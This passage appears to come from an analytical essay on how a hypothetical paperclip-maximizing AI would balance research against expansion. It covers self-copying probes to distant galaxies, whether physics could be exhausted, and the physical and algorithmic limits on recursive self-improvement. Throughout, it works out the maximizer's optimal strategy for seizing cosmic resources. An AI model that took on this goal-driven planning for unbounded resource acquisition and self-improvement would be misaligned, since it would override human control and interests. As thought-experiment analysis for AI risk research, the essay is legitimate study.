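If the agent can expand and do research at the same time, it loses only the resources that the research consumes. A project that uses up one star breaks even at a gain of one part in 10²² (between 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻²³ over Ord's range for the number of stars). If research delays expansion by a year, the agent loses as much as it would by using up about two trillion stars. It should therefore avoid delaying expansion for research whenever it can.

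This may be easy once the agent can build a self-copying probe. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send such probes directly to every galaxy within reach. Their plan starts with taking Mercury apart over about 31 years and using the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Electromagnetic guns or lasers then launch the probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine and the rocket needed to slow it down on arrival.

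| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 116 million | About 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 percent | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | About 2.3 hours |

These galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and partly because their probes coast and gradually lose speed as space expands. The estimates depend on technology that doesn't exist. With 500-ton machines instead of 30-gram ones, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be difficult to leave our own small group of galaxies.

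Even if the agent spent 11,400 years on research, it would lose very little if it chose its targets in the right order. Each year, only the few galaxies at the edge of its reach become unreachable. It could send probes to those first and leave nearer galaxies for later, since they will stay within reach for billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 antimatter probes per galaxy to make up for collisions with dust. At that rate, sending probes to three galaxies a year would take the energy the Sun emits in about six microseconds. The agent could keep researching at home for a very long time without losing any galaxy that its probes could have reached.

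### The wait calculation

It is sometimes worth waiting for better probes. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes an "incentive trap" in which travelers may keep putting off a voyage because they expect faster ships to overtake them. He shows that if speeds grow steadily, one departure date gives the earliest arrival, so travelers can avoid the trap by leaving then.

Suppose the journey would take τ₀ years today and speeds double every *h* years. A ship that leaves after *t* years arrives after

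t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

years in total. This sum is smallest when the journey itself has shrunk to about 1.44 × *h* years. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimates from the record of vehicles between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft that top speeds have doubled about every 15 years. If that continued, a journey that takes 100 years today would be worth putting off for 33 years. The ship would then need only 22 years and arrive after 55. If the journey already took less than about 22 years, the travelers should leave at once.

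Kennedy assumed much slower growth of 1.4 percent a year. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), he advised travelers to Barnard's Star, six light-years away, to leave in about 635 years and expect a 145-year journey. Those numbers add up to 780 years, but Heller gives Kennedy's minimum total as 712. The formula fits Heller's figure better, since it makes the journey about 72 years long.

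Unlike Kennedy's travelers, a maximizer cares much more about how many galaxies it reaches than about when it gets there. It owns all the ships, so it loses almost nothing if one overtakes another. For the most distant galaxies, waiting a year enlarges its reach if probes get faster by more than about one part in 16 billion. Even tiny improvements can therefore justify waiting, but probes can't exceed the speed of light. If the agent began with probes at 99 percent of light speed and halved the gap to light speed every 15 years, further waiting would stop enlarging its reach after about 350 years.

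Kennedy also argued against waiting for a breakthrough. In his final paragraph, which the blog Centauri Dreams quotes, he says that growth is the sum of progress in many fields, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the overall rate suddenly. A maximizer might have better reasons to expect breakthroughs, especially early on. But it could send the probes it had and launch faster ones later, though this would waste some probes.

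### Sending designs after the probes

The agent can keep researching how to make paperclips after its probes leave and send them what it learns, because a radio or laser message travels at the speed of light and will overtake any probe. If a probe flies a billion light-years at 80 percent of light speed, a message sent up to 250 million years after launch will still get there first (ignoring the expansion of space). At 99 percent, the limit is about ten million years. The agent can also tell the probe to wait for instructions after it arrives, as long as the matter is still there to convert.

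The early probes therefore need only enough technology to reach a galaxy, secure its matter and receive messages. Storage should not be a problem, since Armstrong and Sandberg note that DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, a few grams could hold their estimate of all human data. The probes could carry everything the agent knew at launch, and the agent could transmit whatever it learned afterward.

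The region that a message from home can reach shrinks at the same rate as the affectable universe, so a discovery made at home a billion years from now could help about 80 percent of the galaxies, and one made ten billion years from now only about 20 percent. The limit is stricter for results sent back home, because a probe can reach a galaxy and report back only if the galaxy is within about 8.2 billion light-years, a region that contains about two billion galaxies. Results from experiments farther out could never reach home, though they might help the galaxies around them.

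Ord expects the expansion to have isolated every group of galaxies from all the others after about 150 billion years. A discovery made in our Local Group after that could raise the yield of its 55 galaxies instead of 20 billion, so it would be worth roughly 360 million times less. Each group would also have to do its own research. The agent therefore has a strong reason to finish the research that every galaxy needs while they can still share the results. Neighboring groups could exchange hundreds of messages before they lost contact.

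### As the stock runs down

Discoveries lose value as the remaining stock shrinks. If a project is certain to succeed and uses up one star, the smallest gain that justifies it depends on the stock as follows.

| Stars left | Smallest worthwhile gain |
|---|---|
| 10²² | One part in 10²² |
| 10¹¹ | One part in 100 billion |
| 1,000 | About 0.1 percent |
| 10 | About 11 percent |

With ten stars left, the agent would turn down an improvement of 10 percent. This effect supports Yudkowsky's prediction that research tapers off, but it becomes significant very late. A project that uses up one star for a gain of one part in a billion remains worthwhile until only a billion stars are left, and by then the agent has converted all but one part in ten trillion of its original stock. For most of the agent's history, research will decline mainly because good ideas run out, with a shortage of matter becoming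 the main cause only at the very end.

Waste can slow the effect further. If a fusion plant turns 60 percent of a star into paperclips and the agent keeps the other 40 percent in a form it can process again, that matter still counts as remaining stock, and a better method found later can recover much of the loss. Finished paperclips could also become raw material if the agent learned to make smaller ones and its definition of a paperclip allowed them.

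### Harvest first, convert late

The agent can also keep discoveries useful by collecting matter early and converting it late. Suppose ten improvements arrive at even intervals, and each raises the yield by 1 percent of its original level. If the agent converts its matter steadily over the same period, it gains about 5 percent, because on average half the matter has already been converted when an improvement arrives. If it waits for the last improvement before converting any, it gains the full 10 percent.

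An agent that doesn't discount the future loses little by storing matter before converting it into paperclips. The main loss arises if it values each paperclip by how many seconds it lasts. If all paperclips will perish in 10¹⁵ years, delaying conversion by a year loses one part in 10¹⁵. Delaying departure by a year loses one part in five billion, about 200,000 times as much. So the agent should leave early and put off conversion, which fits Yudkowsky's guess that a long phase of harvesting would come before manufacture. While it waits, it has reason to take apart heavy stars before they collapse and to gather matter before the expansion of the universe carries it away.

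Some early conversion might still make sense. The agent may need to build some factories to learn how they perform. Also, if raw matter is easier to lose than finished paperclips, even a small yearly risk of losing it would outweigh the benefit of waiting. A one in a trillion chance each year is a thousand times the loss from delay in the example above.

Ord describes another reason to use resources late, which is that thinking could take less energy then. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. In 500 billion years, the background temperature would be about a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could erase about a trillion times as many bits. By then the groups of galaxies could no longer share results. But if 360 million groups each repeated the same calculation, they would together use less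 than a thousandth of the energy that doing it once takes today.

Even so, the maximizer would probably do most of its calculations early. Making iron leaves it with plenty of energy, and waiting 500 billion years would lose it 0.05 percent of its paperclip-seconds if paperclips last 10¹⁵ years. Ord treats the trillionfold saving as an upper bound, because reliable hardware may be impossible at such low temperatures. He also notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel questioned the usefulness of waiting in a 2019 paper. Waiting would suit a calculation that needs more energy than the agent has today, provided the answer could still improve the yield of whatever matter remained in each group.

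## Could it run out of physics to discover?

The most valuable of the imaginary projects considered so far, making paperclips from dark matter and intergalactic gas, depends partly on unknown physics. Physicists disagree about how much physics is left to discover. Some expect people to find every fundamental law one day, and others expect the search never to end. A third view is that some undiscovered laws will make no practical difference. A paperclip maximizer would care only about practical difference, so it might stop looking before it had found every law.

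### Announcements that physics was nearly complete

In *Seeking New Laws*, the last of his 1964 lectures at Cornell, the physicist Richard Feynman said that physics could not keep producing new laws for a thousand years. Either people would learn all the laws, so that predictions always agreed with experiments, or experiments would become harder and more expensive while explaining less and less. He compared his own time to the discovery of America, which could happen only once. *Theories of Everything* (2012) describes a similar view, in which physics runs out of things to discover, as the exploration of the globe did.

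The comparison with exploration is imperfect because explorers knew the size of the Earth long before they had mapped it, so they could work out how much was left, but nobody knows how many laws of physics there are. Feynman also argued that an endless series of deeper levels would become boring, but this applies to physicists and not to a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't get bored.

In 1894 Albert Michelson suggested that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Within three years, physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron. His own 1887 experiment with Edward Morley had already found that light has the same speed however the observer moves, which nobody explained satisfactorily until Einstein in 1905.

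In a 1980 lecture reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (1994), Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. They did not, and Hawking had been cautious because physicists had thought they were close at least twice before. Around 1900, they believed that continuum mechanics, which treats matter as smooth, would explain everything once they had measured enough properties such as elasticity and viscosity. The discovery of atomic structure and quantum theory ended that hope. In the late 1920s, Max Born told visitors to Göttingen that physics would be over in six months. Paul Dirac had just found an equation for the electron, and people expected a similar one for the proton, but the discovery of the neutron and nuclear forces showed that more physics remained.

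These mistakes show that physicists are bad at judging how much is left to discover. There could still be a last discovery, even though past predictions of it came too early.

Still, a maximizer that believed Michelson in 1894 would have made far fewer paperclips. Nobody then knew about atomic nuclei, so it would have had no reason to think that hydrogen could become iron. Without that knowledge, it would have made only about one in 760 of the paperclips possible from a star like the Sun.

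### A limit on how much there is to learn

The claim that an agent could learn all the laws can be stated precisely. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that, like AIXI, considers every law a computer could calculate and gives more weight to laws with shorter programs. It then shifts weight toward laws that predict its observations well.

Suppose the predictor receives a stream of bits from its instruments. Before each bit arrives, it gives a probability that the bit will be 0, and the true law gives one too. Let Sₙ be the expected square of the difference between these two probabilities for the *n*th bit. Solomonoff proved a limit on the total, which *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states as

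S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ K · (ln 2) / 2

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true law. If the program has 10,000 bits, the total squared error can't exceed about 3,500, even over infinite time. Assigning a 50% probability to a bit that the law makes certain gives a squared error of 0.25, so the expected number of such guesses is at most about 14,000. For guesses that are wrong by ten percentage points, the limit is about 350,000.

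Ten thousand bits is a plausible length for the basic equations. Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, counts 24 numbers that physicists have to measure because the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, doesn't determine them. Writing all 24 to ten digits takes about 800 bits, which leaves 9,200 for the equations. If the exact values have endless digits with no pattern, no finite program can specify them, and the total error has no fixed limit, though it would typically grow only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

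The limit allows for randomness, because an agent that assigns the true probability to an atom's decay makes no error by this measure. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* also gives a limit on how many more wrong predictions the ideal predictor makes than a predictor that had the law from the start.

This limit, like the one on what Inq can learn, doesn't show when the learning ends. Cohen and colleagues mention worlds in which some effects are visible only at exponentially growing intervals, so an agent could make its first mistakes about them after a trillion years. The theorem also covers only what the agent observes. An agent that never collides particles at high energies might predict all its readings perfectly without learning what such collisions would produce.

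The program for the agent's observations also has to include facts about how the universe began and where the agent is. Hawking argued in 1980 that a theory without such starting conditions is incomplete. If these facts took 10²⁰ bits to describe, the limit on the total error would be 10¹⁶ times higher. The agent could then keep being surprised for a very long time, though more by where things are than by the laws of physics.

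No computer can run the ideal predictor exactly (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020), so a real maximizer would do worse. The theorem also assumes that a computable law governs the whole stream. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) studied streams in which only some bits follow a computable pattern, as when every second bit repeats the one before it and the rest are arbitrary. The predictor's errors on the patterned bits still approach zero, but for some patterns they add up to infinity. The squared errors have a finite total, but the upper bound on that total grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. For a 10,000-bit program, the bound could have thousands of digits, which is too large to help an agent plan its research.

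### Laws that are too expensive to test

The science writer John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that physicists would get stuck before they found the last laws. His main reason, he recalls in *The End of Physics?* (2025), was that string theory, the best-known candidate for a theory of everything, concerns events at about 10⁻³⁵ meters, far too small for "any conceivable experiment" to probe. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory by 2020, and he won the bet. The physicist Philip Anderson called this sort of pessimism "Horganism" and thought it might be self-fulfilling.

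The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science has no last discovery, but that each important one takes far more resources than the one before, so progress slows without ever stopping. This resembles Feynman's second possibility. For humans, the slowdown could in effect end discovery, because governments will pay only so much for an accelerator.

A maximizer would have more resources than human physicists. To probe distances of 10⁻³⁵ meters directly, it would need collisions of about 10²⁸ electron volts (eV), roughly 10¹⁵ times the energy of those at the Large Hadron Collider. A straight accelerator with a field of 30 million volts per meter, which engineers can already produce, would have to be about 40,000 light-years long, less than half the width of the Milky Way. At one tonne per meter, it would contain less matter than Mars.

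Almost all the particles would miss each other. By a rough estimate, one collision would take as much energy as the Sun emits in a decade or two, even with beams only a nanometer wide. Nobody knows whether such a machine could work, since it would have to keep its beams aligned across thousands of light-years of drifting gas and stars. But it would use far less matter and energy than a single star contains, so even a tiny chance of a useful discovery would justify trying.

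Such an accelerator might also be the last one worth building. Many physicists expect collisions well above that energy to form black holes, which would hide whatever happened at smaller distances.

### Gödel's theorem and the laws of physics

The best-known argument that discovery never ends comes from mathematical logic. In a 2004 book review quoted in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (Silver, 2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that Kurt Gödel had proved pure mathematics inexhaustible. He concluded that physics is inexhaustible too, because its laws include the rules of mathematics.

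Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent and includes the basic axioms of arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in it (Solomon Feferman, *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, 2006). A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer could check.

Gödel gave every formula and proof a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement D that is equivalent to "D has no proof in this system". If D had a proof, one could check it by calculation, so the system would also prove that D has a proof. That contradicts D, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of D, which means D is true.

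Feferman replied to Dyson that the unprovable statements are about whole numbers, not time, mass or charge, so the specifically physical laws could still be complete. He added that physicists rarely use the kind of arithmetic in which the problem arises. Standard set theory covers all the mathematics they apply, and he conjectured that a system that proves no more about whole numbers than ordinary arithmetic does would be enough. He concluded that Gödel's theorem is "neither here nor there" for the fundamental laws. In The New York Review of Books of July 2004, Dyson gave up the argument from Gödel but still held that science is inexhaustible, and he thanked Feferman for explaining why nobody needs the theorem to believe it.

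Hawking had changed his mind two years earlier, partly because of Gödel. He pointed out that physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe, so a theory of everything refers to itself, like the statement in Gödel's proof. He also argued that a theory has to be stored in something. Storing information takes energy, energy has mass, and too much mass in one place collapses into a black hole. This limits the information a region can hold to an amount proportional to its surface area. No existing version of M-theory, the larger theory that includes string theory, properly accounts for this limit. Hawking suspected that a version that did would still be incomplete.

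Hawking offers his first point as an analogy. His second limits how accurately an agent inside the universe can predict it, but not how short the laws can be. The rules of chess fit on a single page, though no library could hold every possible game. Hawking was also glad that the search would continue, because without new discoveries "we would stagnate". A paperclip maximizer would have only practical reasons to continue, but Hawking wrote that such reasons had never driven the search for a complete theory, and that the Standard Model seemed adequate for all practical purposes for at least the next hundred years.

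Hawking's example shows how little an unproved theorem might matter to the maximizer. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Hawking imagines dividing an even number of wooden blocks into two piles, each with a prime number of blocks. For any given number of blocks, a finite number of trials will show whether this is possible. The maximizer's stars contain fewer than about 10⁷⁹ atoms, so it will never have to divide a larger pile, and whether the conjecture holds for larger numbers has no effect on what it can build.

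### Finite laws with endless consequences

Feferman thought a different kind of inexhaustibility was much more important in practice. Any set of accepted principles has infinitely many provable consequences, and people have worked out only a finite number of them. Brian Greene, whose book Dyson was reviewing, made a similar point in the same issue. He wrote that finding the basic laws would finish only one chapter of science.

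The laws of matter already illustrate this. Dirac's equation and Maxwell's equations for light cover most of physics and all of chemistry in principle. But Hawking noted in 1980 that physicists had solved Dirac's equation exactly only for hydrogen, the simplest atom. Frank Wilczek likewise writes in *Future Summary* that we can deduce numerical results directly from the laws only in special, simple cases. Each extra two-state particle doubles how many numbers it can take to specify a quantum state, just as each extra ingredient doubles the number of Jones's recipes. Feynman was bothered that, under the known laws, a computer would need infinitely many steps to work out exactly what happens in any tiny region of space (quoted on TodayInSci).

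In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, Anderson argued that even if we can reduce everything to simple laws, we may not be able to reconstruct the universe from them. Large collections of particles behave in ways that call for new concepts, so solid-state physics is as fundamental in its own way as particle physics. On this view, a maximizer that knew every law would still have to do experiments to find out which alloys crack and which catalysts work, because it couldn't calculate the answers.

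A paperclip maximizer would not need to answer every question in physics. If it is choosing between two alloys for its factories and their calculated yields match to one part in a million, choosing the wrong one loses at most about one part in a million of the yield. Each further decimal place makes the possible gain ten times smaller, and the calculation usually gets harder. With 10²² stars at stake, a calculation that uses up one star is worth taking to 22 decimal places at most.

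Hawking's limit on information also implies that a finite region can contain only a finite number of distinguishable machines. The consequences that matter to the agent are therefore finite too, but there are far too many for it to work through. It would stop when the remaining calculations were no longer worth the energy.

### Is the physics that matters already known?

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Sean Carroll (2021) argues that we already know all the laws of particles and forces that underlie everyday life, although physics as a whole may be far from finished. He doesn't claim that anyone has worked out chemistry or psychology from these laws. Following Wilczek, he calls them the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity, restricted to gravity that isn't extremely strong.

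Carroll's argument relies on effective field theory, which describes events below a chosen energy per particle, called the cutoff (Λ), without requiring knowledge of what happens above it. Unknown heavy particles can still affect events below the cutoff, but only through corrections that shrink as the energy falls. A typical correction is about (E/Λ)², where E is the energy of the event. Accelerators have tested individual collisions up to about 10¹¹ eV. With that cutoff, the correction is about 10⁻²¹ for a chemical reaction at 3 eV, and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen, which releases 1.8 × 10⁷ eV.

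New particles could also matter if they interacted with ordinary matter at low energies. Collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can create any particle that can bounce off an electron, because the same interaction governs both events. Experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured how quickly the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of light particle it can decay into. The result, 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, matches the three known kinds and rules out another light particle that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos interact so rarely that of the about 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, roughly one hits an atom. Other experiments show that any unknown force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimeter must be weaker than gravity.

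This is a better argument than Michelson had. Physicists could find out where Newton's theory of gravity would fail only by testing it, but an effective field theory comes with a range of energies at which it should work, provided that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold there. Carroll lists possible exceptions, such as a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it and a cantaloupe would not. He sees little reason to expect any. If one existed, a maximizer building machines around 10²² stars would have many opportunities to notice it during routine monitoring.

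Carroll also thinks that new particles will have few technological uses. He suggests that the last discovery in fundamental physics that engineers put to use was the pion, in 1947. The particles still to be found either interact too weakly to manipulate or take huge accelerators to produce and then decay within zeptoseconds. In one zeptosecond (10⁻²¹ seconds), light travels less than a hundredth of the width of an atom. A maximizer could easily build the accelerators, but it couldn't make the particles last longer.

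### Neutron stars and black holes

Carroll defines everyday life by what a typical human experiences, and excludes black holes, the surroundings of neutron stars, dark matter and dark energy. Wilczek goes further in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), writing that the Core Theory completes the analysis of matter for practical purposes, including engineering and astrophysics. Neither had in mind an agent that could take a neutron star apart, so the table compares some of a maximizer's activities with the tested range.

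| Activity | Energy per particle | Within tested physics? |
|---|---|---|
| Bending and joining metal | A few eV | Yes |
| Fusing hydrogen into iron | Up to about 10⁸ eV | Yes |
| Flying through gas at 99 percent of light speed | About 2 × 10⁹ eV | Yes, though above Carroll's everyday limit of 10⁹ eV |
| Mining a neutron star | A few times 10⁸ eV | The energies are, but the gravity may not be |
| Recovering matter from inside a black hole | Unknown | No |

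Most of the maximizer's work is therefore within the tested range, including fusion, which brings its largest known gain. In the first four rows, it may still be unable to calculate what will happen, but it can measure the results without fully understanding them.

Neutron stars contain roughly one percent as much matter as other stars do. Lifting that matter out would take more than ten times the energy it could release by fusing into iron, though other stars could supply the difference. Black holes probably contain between one and ten percent as much matter as stars do. By current theory, their matter comes back only as faint radiation, and a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. New physics that let the agent recover all this matter would raise its stock by about ten percent at most, which could still be as much matter as 10²¹ stars contain.

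An engineer could also use things that never affect everyday life. Carroll's argument allows for heavy particles that are extremely rare. Some unconfirmed theories predict one such particle, the magnetic monopole, which could destroy protons one after another without being used up. A single monopole might be a valuable machine part, although more useful to an agent that wanted energy than to one that wanted iron.

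### What unknown physics could be worth

Dark matter is probably the largest supply of material that new physics could make usable. Measurements by the Planck satellite imply about 5.4 times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, so using both would give the agent about 6.4 times as much material as using ordinary matter alone. Most ordinary matter is thin gas, which the agent could collect without discovering new physics. The table separates the gain from collecting gas from the gain from using dark matter, based on Ord's figure of 98 percent for the two together.

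| Usable matter | Amount, with stars as 1 | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 1 | Known physics |
| Stars and gas | About 8 | Known physics and much better engineering |
| Stars, gas and dark matter | About 50 | Unknown physics |

Even if dark matter could become iron, the agent would have trouble collecting it. Near the Sun, a cube about 1,200 kilometers on each side contains only one gram of it. At dark matter's typical speeds, a perfect collector with an area of one square meter would catch a gram in about 270,000 years and less than four kilograms in a billion years. A collector that weighed more than that would take more matter to build than it gathered in that time. Dark matter also passes through whole planets almost without interacting, which is why Carroll doubts anyone could use it.

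Other discoveries could be worth even more. Faster-than-light travel would let the agent reach at least 20 times as many galaxies, but it would violate relativity, one of the best-tested parts of the Core Theory. Research into proton decay could also be valuable to an agent that cares how long its paperclips last, but only if it could use the results to make them last longer.

Carroll gives good reasons for his conclusion but says they are not a proof. The lack of proof hardly matters to a human engineer. But all the dark matter within a maximizer's reach is equivalent to about 4 × 10²³ stars, so even a one in a trillion chance of making it usable is worth about 400 billion stars. A civilization with one planet can therefore assume that undiscovered laws don't matter in practice much more safely than an agent with billions of galaxies can.

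The chance of success would fall with each failed research program. Suppose the agent starts with a one in a thousand chance that dark matter is usable. Each program uses one star and, if dark matter is usable, has a 50 percent chance of finding out how. Each failure roughly halves the probability that dark matter is usable. After 68 failures, the next program would be worth less than one star, and the agent would stop.

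This assumes that each program's chance of success is independent of the others' results. If all 68 relied on the same mistaken idea about what dark matter is, they would all fail for the same reason, and the agent would need a different idea to test.

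## Does improving its own intelligence reach a limit?

A paperclip maximizer has reason to do research on its own mind, because a more intelligent agent might think of ways to use dark matter that would never occur to a less intelligent one. The improved mind might then be better at finding the next improvement. In 1965 I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" of this kind. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. His argument explains how such growth could start, but not how far it would go.

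### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the key issue is the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". These returns are the extra intelligence an agent gains when it uses its existing intelligence to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. In Chicago this average, called *k*, reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for intelligence:

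- *Fizzle (k below 1).* Performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort. A million units of work might bring 13.8 units of improvement. If the agent adds those to its million and tries again, it gets 13.8 units again, plus about 0.00001.
- *Combustion (k slightly above 1).* Machines gradually take over research, and progress speeds up in the way that economic growth might, with no single machine far ahead.
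- *Explosion (k well above 1).* An agent quickly rewrites its own software, and uses the intelligence it gains to design better hardware.

Yudkowsky adds that a rational agent, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around whatever slows it down. But even if *k* is large, growth may not continue forever, since a reactor contains a limited amount of uranium.

### Growth with and without a ceiling

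Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent researchers have adapted an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

Here *A* is capability, *L* is research effort and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as capability rises. If machines do the research, effort rises in proportion to capability, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. (Ord points out that *A* in these models usually measures efficiency, since a program that runs twice as fast does the work of two researchers without being any cleverer.)

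Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of capability takes a year. If λ is 0.75, each doubling takes 16 percent less time than the one before, and the equation gives infinite capability after about 6.3 years. If λ is 0.25, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to become infinitely capable. One obstacle is that each round of self-improvement takes time. If that time can't fall below some minimum, an agent can complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date, so its capability stays finite however much each round adds.

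Another obstacle is a ceiling, *K*. One simple way to include it is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/K), which gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. At a millionth of the ceiling, the growth rate is 99.9999 percent of what it would be without one. At half the ceiling it is 50 percent, and at 99 percent of the ceiling it is 1 percent.

If the ceiling is a million times the starting capability, the agent with λ = 0.75 comes within a millionth of it after about 6.8 years, and the agent with λ = 0.25 does so after about 720 years. People living through the growth would experience these two cases very differently, but a maximizer that delayed its expansion for 720 years would lose only about one part in seven million of the galaxies within reach. The height of the ceiling matters far more to the maximizer than whether growth speeds up or slows down on the way there.

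The equation also assumes that effort keeps rising with capability. A maximizer would choose how much effort to put in, so its capability could level off below the ceiling once further improvements were no longer worth the resources.

### Energy and speed limits on computing

Ord lists several possible limits to self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and would have a limited supply of matter and energy. A machine might also reach the limits of its type of chip, its type of algorithm or its data, or get stuck earlier because of a flaw in its original design. Only some of these limits follow from known physics.

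Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At room temperature, a joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about ten erasures for each arithmetic operation on low-precision numbers. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times as many as current chips perform. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might exceed that.

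With chips at this limit, the Sun's whole output would power about 10⁴⁶ operations per second. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. The Sun could therefore power as much computing as at least 10³⁰ human brains perform.

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a given mass can process only so much information per second. A later theorem, which Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies to all matter, states the limit in terms of energy:

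operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ

Here *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd calculated the limits for a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one liter. If it used all its mass as energy, it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, and its temperature would be about a billion degrees. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the limits are about a thousand times lower if the computer works on many steps at once and a billion times lower if it does them one after another.

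The speed of light causes a different problem. Each bit in Lloyd's computer could flip several billion times before a signal crossed the machine, so the computer has to divide its work into parts that rarely need each other's results. A signal would take about 100,000 years to cross a mind spread across the Milky Way. Such a mind could work on an enormous number of separate questions, but a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before would go no faster than on a small computer.

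These are all limits on computing, and Hutter warns against equating speed with intelligence. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings don't, it can think more about each observation, but observations don't arrive any faster. If a furnace takes a day to cool, an agent that thinks a million times faster than a person can do about 2,700 years of human thinking while it waits for the result. At some point it will have drawn every useful conclusion from the data it already has.

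### Is there a best program?

Better algorithms can make up for slow hardware, so the agent might keep improving its programs after its chips reach their limits. Two theorems appear to conflict on whether these improvements could end.

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no best program. For every program that solves such a problem, another solves it much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. An agent working on one of these problems could, in theory, improve its program forever.

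Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, instead describes a single program, *M*, that is nearly as fast as any rival on every problem with an exact definition. Part of *M* works through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time. Another part calculates those time limits for the input in question. The rest, which gets 80 percent of the computing time, runs the fastest program found so far. If some program provably solves the problem for input *x* within time t(x), then

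time taken by M ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

The constants *c* and *d* depend on the program but not on the input. For example, the standard way to multiply two *n* by *n* tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps. A known method's step count grows as n^2.81, and Hutter notes that nobody knows whether there is a method whose step count grows only as n² log n. If there is one, and it has suitable proofs, *M* will take at most about five times as many steps as that method on large enough tables, even if nobody ever discovers it.

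Hutter's and Blum's results don't contradict each other, because *M* skips programs that have no proof of correctness. No computer could list all of Blum's ever-faster programs anyway.

The agent couldn't end its research on algorithms just by switching on *M*, because the constant *c* in Hutter's theorem is too large. It roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof that *M* has to find. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, *c* is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) reports Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Hutter acknowledges that these constants are "tremendous", and that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. "Build a better factory" is poorly specified unless the agent already has an exact model of the factory.

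Blum's theorem has equally little practical effect. It concerns problems with infinitely many inputs, and the faster programs also get longer. Only a finite number of different programs can fit in a fixed amount of memory, so for any finite set of tasks, one of them must be the best or tie for best. The agent still couldn't find it by trying them all, because there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of just 1,000 bits.

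The maximizer therefore can't rely on either theorem to decide when to stop, and has to estimate how much a faster program would save. A program that halves the resources a calculation uses saves resources only when that calculation is run, so better algorithms are worth little if the maximizer has few calculations left to do.

### When more intelligence stops helping

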